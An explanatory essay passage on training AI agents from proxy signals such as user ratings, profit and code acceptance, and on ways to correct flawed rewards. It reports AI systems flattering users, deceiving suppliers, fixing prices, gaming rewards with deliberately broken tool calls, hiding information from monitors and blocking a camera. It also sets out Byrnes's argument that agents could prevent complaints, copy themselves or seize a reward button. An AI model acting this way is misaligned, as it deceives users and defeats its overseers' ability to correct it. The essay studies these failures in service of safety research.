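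Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny. The 28% increase is only about 0.03 percentage points because hearts are rare. If the share of hearts means the share of replies that got one, then under the same relationship the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95, across ten models, between the reward model's average score and the change in hearts in A/B tests. Meta could therefore predict how many hearts a new model would get, and this remained true after training. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, and chance could explain the gaps between the rises in score and the rises in hearts. These results concern only hearts, so they don't give a company the trial-level evidence it needs on whether models that get more hearts also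 keep more users.

Meta could have found that out by counting how many users of each version came back, if the test ran long enough. The paper reports no such result. Han and colleagues mention retention as a possible future signal and warn that long-term signals can be much harder to model.

Some users may well have preferred the warmer replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, and the version with a weight of 0.1 gained almost 10% more hearts without the repeated goodbyes. But the reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so a reply's high predicted chance of getting a heart would give a user looking up a fact little reason to trust it.

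### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter and agree with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

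The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. But it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it published no experiment that separates their effects. Its account is therefore good evidence that the changes together increased sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward was the main cause.

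Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test compared the two models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure similar things to the reward. Suppose a user wants to send her boss an angry email, and the model tells her she is right. She may give the answer a thumbs up before she sends the email, and the A/B test will count the rating as a success whatever her boss does next.

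OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It kept thumbs ratings as a signal because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but a signal that is good at finding bad answers can still be a poor guide to which of two pleasant answers is better.

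### Simulated shoppers and voters

Real users supplied the signals at Meta, Pinterest and OpenAI. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead had GPT-4o mini simulate an audience of 20 people with different life stories, which allowed them to check whether training for approval makes models less honest. A small Llama model from Meta and a small Qwen model from Alibaba wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, statements for American political candidates and posts about news articles.

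Each model wrote two messages, the audience chose between them, and training made messages like the winner more likely. In a variation, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o compared new messages with the product description, biography or article and flagged false claims and other problems.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs combine results from different models or training methods, so the table lists each gain beside the honesty result for the same model.

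| Task | Model | What it learned from | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70%, 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| News posts | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% |
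| News posts | Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |

The result for sales is much weaker than "a 14.0% rise" suggests, because misleading pitches increased by only about three per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The result for Qwen's news posts is much clearer, since the share with false information nearly tripled. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate and also won more often.

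El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly less common. Training on approval can therefore make a model less honest, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

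A simulated shopper chooses a product from its sales pitch and never receives it. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated shopper couldn't check the claim, but a real customer might notice the wrong material when the parcel arrived and send it back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims because they have information that the simulation lacks.

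Real people also compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy, which is very close to the simulated result. This supports using the simulation to predict what people find persuasive. Nobody bought anything, so the study doesn't show whether customers would have been satisfied.

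### A vending machine run for profit

Profit is one of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows how current agents pursue it. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some suppliers are adversarial, so an agent that trusts them all will do badly.

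In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of three other new models colluded with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers.

| Model | Average balance | Behaviour towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
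| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

The balance counts goods that were never paid for as a gain and leaves out the supplier's loss. It probably measures fairly well what a dishonest owner wants, but most owners would also want to avoid being sued.

Among Anthropic's earlier Claude models, too, a lower balance can go with better conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but showed none of the deceptive behaviour Andon Labs had found in them, although it still took part in some price cartels. Its successor, Opus 5, averaged $11,182. In a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with rival machines and paid only $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It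 also described price fixing as possibly illegal, then later proposed similar arrangements.

We can't conclude that deception made Opus 5 earn more, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. But if developers trained an agent on the balance, they would reinforce whichever tricks raised it, and a refund would count only as a loss unless it brought the customer back.

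The newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, ranked only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark in November, apparently in part because it realised it was being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the model remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its balance may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

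Real profit is much harder to learn from. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. In early December 2026, eight of the ventures on its website had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. One that printed funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. These sales would give an agent almost no data to learn from, which is also why Meta trained its ad writer on clicks.

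### Code that users keep

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in, and its users provide a signal every time they accept or ignore a suggestion. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and offers to do it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the basic reward with an example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance that she accepts is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

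0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated, for instance because it accounts for the length of the suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer to ignore. For example, if they had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

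This signal seems to have served people well. The reward includes a penalty for interrupting the programmer, so the model can't gain by flooding her with suggestions. She can also usually tell whether a few lines of code are what she was about to type. She may still accept a bug without noticing, and Cursor didn't report in its post how often that happened or whether the figures came from a randomised test.

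In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the company's similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. The company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for obvious problems and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error, but the share of edits that users keep is a better measure of what they want than their first impression of the code.

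Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to write broken tool commands, such as an invalid command to read a file, on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken commands, so these failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures.

Composer also started to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Users often want such questions when a request is ambiguous, so a few more of them would not have looked suspicious. But nothing in the reward discouraged the model from continuing to ask, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

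Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught when models serve real users, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when a model doesn't help. This is plausible for code, where many failures show up within the hour, but less so for the angry email or for ads. Someone who buys the wrong watch case because of an ad complains to the seller, and the complaint may never reach the company that trained the model.

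## Correcting a reward after the agent is in use

Cursor caught its model's tricks because programmers notice within hours when an assistant stops being useful. Silver and Sutton hope that grounded rewards in general can be corrected in a similar way. In their two-level scheme, users' feedback keeps adjusting the reward, so trial and error can often fix a bad one before it does much damage. Whether this works depends largely on the kind of harm.

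A complaint can protect other users only if somebody notices that something is wrong and connects it to the agent. Both have to happen early, especially if the harm is irreversible.

| Harm | Does the user notice? | How soon? | Does she blame the agent? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant asks needless questions | Yes | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Pills from a sleep coach leave her groggy | Yes | The next day | Probably | Usually |
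| A shopping assistant's credit offers put her in debt | Yes | Months | Perhaps, or she blames herself | Partly |
| A drug that slows her pulse raises her risk of a heart attack | Only if she has one | Months or years | Rarely | No |

Feedback should deal well with the first two harms. The last row is based on the SIGNIFY patients with limiting angina. About 76 of every 1,000 on ivabradine had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with about 65 of every 1,000 on placebo. If the drug caused the difference, most of the 76 would have had a heart attack or died without it too, and none of them could know whether they were among the 11 it harmed.

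### What satisfied users can't report

The scheme learns from reported satisfaction, which is itself a surrogate, and there is good evidence that satisfaction can be higher where the true outcome is worse. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone on a course the same exam. Professors whose students got better marks also got better evaluations, but those students did worse in follow-on courses. A tutor trained on either marks or satisfaction would have learned to teach like the professors whose students did worse later.

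When a harm is delayed, feedback can even make the reward worse. Suppose the fitness coach is still working with the fifty-year-old woman who gets out of breath on hills, and it finds that a very strict diet lowers her resting heart rate.

| When | What happens to her | What the scheme learns |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Her heart rate falls by five beats | The diet earns a high reward, so the coach recommends it more |
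| Month 3 | She is lighter, finds hills easier and gives the coach 5 out of 5 | Users are happy when heart rate falls, so it should count for more |
| Year 2 | Her bones have become thinner, which she can't feel | Nothing |
| Year 6 | She slips on ice and breaks her wrist | Nothing, because she blames the ice |

By the time of the fracture, the coach has given the same advice to thousands of other people, partly because of her high rating.

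Even if users did blame the coach, it might not help much. Suppose the diet causes three extra fractures a year for every 1,000 users, and each person affected rates the coach 1 instead of 5 for a whole year. Average satisfaction falls by 0.003 × 4 = 0.012 points. If the diet raises everyone else's satisfaction by 0.1 points, the scheme will keep recommending it.

A company that suspected its coach's advice was weakening users' bones could test for it. If fractures rose from 10 to 13 per 1,000 users a year, a randomised comparison with about 20,000 people in each group would probably detect the difference within a year. Bone scans of a few hundred users could give a warning long before that. But the company would have to think of checking bones, and nothing in the ratings would prompt it to. Once the company added bone density to the reward, the coach's advice could change within weeks, though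 users' bones would recover slowly, if at all.

### Byrnes's critique

Nobody hid anything in the diet example, but Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control reinforcement learning agents, thinks more capable agents would. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton's chapter, he agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that their plan for steering it will fail.

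Several of his examples are ways to maximise the suggested fitness reward. If "steps" means whatever a wearable tracker records, an agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also drug her to increase her sleep, or force her to exercise without end. An agent asked to help somebody learn Spanish over five years might begin by stealing money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner. Including the user's feedback in the reward wouldn't solve this, because the agent could force her to give good feedback.

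On DeepMind's podcast, Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human wellbeing would change course as soon as it started to distress people, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that the designers would have to define distress in code, and the agent could then reduce whatever they defined without making anyone happier.

Developers usually correct unwanted behaviour with what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behaviour, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by circling while on fire. Its developers could have rewarded it for passing waypoints instead. Byrnes thinks this loop works well today and will keep working for some time.

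He expects it to break down once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to intervene could hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. Suppose a plan earns a coach 10 points a month, but would earn only 6 after a complaint led the company to correct the reward. If the complaint comes after three months, the coach gets 3 × 10 + 9 × 6 = 84 points over the year, compared with 120 if there is no complaint. It can therefore gain 36 points by preventing the complaint, perhaps just by telling the user that feeling exhausted is normal at first.

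Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could use a model of the world to predict how its advice will affect the user's heart rate and what she will later say to it. Such an agent could foresee a complaint, whether or not it used that prediction to help her.

Byrnes expects warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, before an agent learns to deceive well. But developers would probably train those signs away and think they had solved the problem. Meanwhile the agents would keep getting more impressive and profitable, so the company's results wouldn't show that the loop of correcting the reward was about to fail.

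Even a perfect reward wouldn't be enough, in his view. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. The real reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward. He illustrates how the estimate and the reward can differ with a person who refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to become someone who craves it. The drug would be rewarding, but she rejects it based on her learned sense of what is good for her. Her refusal is good for her, but a similar refusal by an agent would worry a programmer who was relying on the reward to control it.

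Byrnes also considers the two-level scheme, which he pictures as a small learning system inside the reward that sets the weights on, say, 100 measurements. A user trains this system by pressing buttons marked "good" and "bad". Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing the weights is no use if every possible set leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, and he calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". A footnote in the chapter suggests making the user's feedback the agent's overall goal instead, but that gives the agent a reason to manipulate her.

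The snake pit argument applies only to agents that can find and carry out the most extreme way to raise any reward. For a coach that can only give advice, some weights are clearly better than others, and giving steps less weight led the coach to recommend the exercise bike that the user preferred.

### Do useful agents require a solution anyway?

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers will have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. Suppose a company sets a million AI agents to work on AI research. If training rewards them for papers that look good and code that passes tests, the papers may be wrong and the code may not work. Progress would then stall until somebody found a lasting fix, which could also help make agents safe.

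Byrnes answers that people could press a reward button only when they are sure they won't regret it. An owner who wants a billion dollars can wait until the money is in her account and she has checked where it came from. She doesn't need to understand how the agent earned it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes thinks this would let people make money from an agent until it became able to seize the button.

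The commenter objected that having people grade the results would lose most of the value of automation and be too slow to take agents far beyond human ability. Byrnes replied that the owner only has to look at the finished result, so the agent still does all the work. They also disagreed about how often people can recognise a good result. Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for research on AI safety, because an agent could earn the reward with a convincing but wrong argument. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

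Both could be partly right. Customers who can see that a product doesn't work will push its developer to fix the reward, as happened at Cursor. But this pressure applies only to failures that hurt the developer. A shop can profit from an assistant that puts people in debt, and someone who waits before pressing the reward button would still reward it. Another commenter expected patches to work in every case developers test until one day they fail, and thought the most important question was how capable agents would be by then.

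Much of the critique depends on assumptions about future agents. Byrnes assumes that nearly all their behaviour will come from reinforcement learning, so they won't pick up kindness from human writing. He thinks people can take the apparent niceness of language models at face value, with some caveats, because those models inherit it from people. He also assumes that future agents will plan over long periods and can act on their plans. Sutton has warned in a talk against assuming that AIs that "don't even exist yet" will be terrible. Byrnes replies that the chapter itself makes confident predictions about such AIs, and that people can also reason about rewards in advance.

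The problem of hidden or delayed harm doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. For example, a coach can recommend the strict diet without ever having formed a plan.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has let companies sell a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants ordinary approval if the trial shows a benefit and can withdraw the drug if it doesn't. This correction process has an advantage over user feedback, because the company has to check for the benefit even if no patient complains.

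*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports what had happened by the end of 2021.

| Result | Share of approvals | Median time after approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA accepted that a trial had confirmed the benefit | 50% (139) | 3.2 years |
| Withdrawn | 12% (32) | 10.4 years for approvals from 1992–2001, 9.7 years for 2002–2011 |
| Neither yet | About 38% | |

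In the first two decades, a drug that eventually lost its approval had typically been on sale for about ten years. Of the approvals that had been decided, 81% were successes, but those still undecided may do worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 approved uses of cancer drugs and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials first, so a long delay is itself a warning sign.

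Withdrawal seems to have become faster for cancer drugs. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 31 withdrawn uses up to August 2025. For 23 of these, the original evidence came from trials without a comparison group, and withdrawal took five years on average, ranging from 1.3 to 10.1 years. This average may be too low because it leaves out any failing drug that is still on sale. Of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 were past their deadline.

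The confirmatory trial often measures another surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, and for 23 of them every required trial measured a surrogate. Some drugs with accelerated approval therefore count as having a confirmed benefit only because a second indirect measurement agreed with the first. Many other approvals never go through accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most of the approvals in the study were regular approvals for additional uses and relied on surrogates. Regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm a benefit.

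Correction can be slow, as it was with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 because, in a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The agency thought this was likely to mean healthier babies. In the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women, published in 2019, the drug didn't make babies healthier or reduce early births. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and the agency didn't withdraw it until April 2023, twelve years after the drug went on sale.

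Satisfaction scores would not have helped show whether the drug worked. In the second trial, more than three quarters of the women in both groups reached 37 weeks, so most women who took the drug could reasonably have been grateful for it even if it had made no difference.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company start the confirmatory trial before approval, required companies to report progress every six months, and created a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way only if the trial had begun to enrol patients and had a realistic completion date. In earlier draft guidance for cancer drugs, the FDA encouraged companies to use one randomised trial both to seek accelerated approval, based on an early surrogate, and to confirm the benefit, by following patients for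 longer to measure survival.

An AI company could copy that design by releasing a new policy to most users based on its effect on the signal, keeping a random group on the old one, and following both groups until the true outcome was known. Software companies can recruit people far more easily than drug companies can, and can withdraw a policy in minutes. But Cursor releases new versions of Composer as often as every five hours, and a company working at that pace would have replaced a health coach thousands of times before a five-year trial finished. AI companies also have no equivalent of the FDA to insist on the trial. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists late trials and slow withdrawals among the main criticisms of the drug scheme, even though the FDA can demand trials and withdrawals.

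### Several signals with a limit on each

Since correction can be slow, designers might try to build a reward that needs less of it, for example by limiting a harm instead of subtracting points for it. The shopping assistant that lost five points for each customer in serious debt still gained from a policy that made 1,000 more sales and put 50 more people in debt. Only a penalty of more than 20 points per person would have prevented this. If the designers instead allow at most ten extra people in debt, the policy breaks the limit no matter how many sales it makes.

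Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses this idea to separate helpfulness from harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that it trains one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harmfulness, c. Leaving out a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the goal is to

maximise the average of r, while keeping the average of c at or below τ

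where τ is the limit. In practice, training uses the reward r − λ(c − τ) and keeps adjusting λ, the weight on harm. The weight rises while average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. Designers no longer have to guess the right price of a harm, but they have to decide how much of it to allow.

A limit on average harm can still permit a disaster for a few people. If τ is 0.1, the agent may do 100 units of harm to one user in every 1,000, as long as it doesn't harm the others. Later versions partly address this. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD accounts for the whole distribution of harm.

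Limits can also apply to desirable signals. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of its reply matched that of a real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. Their method finds the level at which each reward stops being useful, then trains the model to reach that level without exceeding it.

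The best limit for each reward changed when both were in use, so designers can't find the limits separately. Raising one reward may also push another past its limit, unless training actively holds the second one there. Moskovitz and colleagues located the limits either by comparing several training runs or by searching during a single run. Both methods required repeated checks of true quality, for which they used automatic measures in place of human judges. For a sleep coach whose true outcome is wellbeing after three months, each check would take three months.

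*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines whether the rule for combining signals can itself push a model towards behaviour that was supposed to be secondary. Wang and colleagues argue that limiting only the reward or only the optimisation isn't enough, because a reshaped signal can still fail under very strong training and less training doesn't fix an unreliable signal. No limit would have stopped the strict diet unless the signals included bone density or something related to it.

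### Keeping the true outcome out of the reward

Designers can also measure something close to the true outcome and, instead of training on it, use it only to decide whether to stop training or return to an earlier version. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a simple form of this, in which people periodically rate the model and training stops when the ratings fall. They note that it is expensive.

A check on the agent's behaviour works only if its results stay out of the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is trained to make a profit on a computer and discovers it can earn money by sending ransomware. A program that scans outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if developers add the scanner's alarms to the reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. The paper compares this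 to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria it can't kill.

Even a measure that is kept out of the reward becomes less reliable when it is used to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions of an AI coach and picks the one with the best wellbeing score. The winner's score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above its true value, purely by luck. If the company repeats this every month, it is also optimising for wellbeing scores, only more slowly than if they were in the reward. It can correct for the luck by retesting the chosen version on people whose scores weren't used to choose it. Random audits serve the same purpose after release.

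### Rewarding steps by their foreseen results

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked. It removes the agent's reason to set up a trick in advance. Ordinary training gives an action credit for everything that follows it. MONA instead trains each action on

R₁ + A

where R₁ is the immediate reward and A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

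Suppose an AI coach is rewarded for lowering blood pressure. It tells a new patient to climb the stairs before her first reading and to rest for ten minutes before her second. Ordinary training would reward the first instruction for the later drop in her readings. With MONA, the reward for that instruction would depend on whether a nurse judged climbing the stairs before a reading to be good for the patient, and not on the later drop.

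Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings where ordinary training leads to tricks of this kind.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward checked that the tests were correct, and later that the program passed them. With ordinary training it wrote tests that were correct but far too easy. Its reward was high, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA it earned less reward and wrote better programs.
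- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the summary for an English applicant was more negative than the one for a Welsh applicant. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.
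- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the published data for a neural network playing the grid game. After ordinary training, the network used the trick 91.5% of the time, while after MONA training it never used the trick and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

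These results support MONA's basic mechanism, but the approval in the grid game came from a formula that already encoded the right behaviour. Heath also tried approval from simple trained models. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat, so this isn't yet evidence that learned approval is safe.

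MONA can't prevent tricks that take a single step. The blood pressure coach could still tell the patient to rest before the second reading, and a nurse would approve of that advice. Flattery also takes only one step. The agent may also gain by making an action sound better to the overseer than it is.

MONA's largest drawback is that it brings back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind. Farquhar and colleagues tested making approval depend on results. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and based approval on the copy's decision. The model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems good, not on its results.

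That limits what the agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because experts didn't see the point of the move. But an overseer can recognise many good steps that she wouldn't have thought of, or ask specialists to judge them. Designers can also let the agent learn from real results over a few steps and use approval only for what comes after. In the grid game, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made the trick more likely.

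Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for agents whose tricks people can no longer detect. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. Byrnes finds it too limiting even for agents with undetectable tricks, because he thinks powerful AI will need long-term goals. He points out that Silver and Sutton welcome strategies people don't understand, while their colleagues at DeepMind consider such strategies dangerous. Byrnes thinks both groups are right, because these strategies make an agent more capable and less safe.

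For the strict diet, an overseer's foresight would work better than user feedback. A doctor who read the plan could predict the bone loss and refuse to approve it years before any user had a reason to complain. But doctors in the 1980s would also have approved of flecainide, which suppressed extra heartbeats as they expected. They learned of the harm from a randomised trial that counted deaths, since patients couldn't report it and the doctors hadn't foreseen it.
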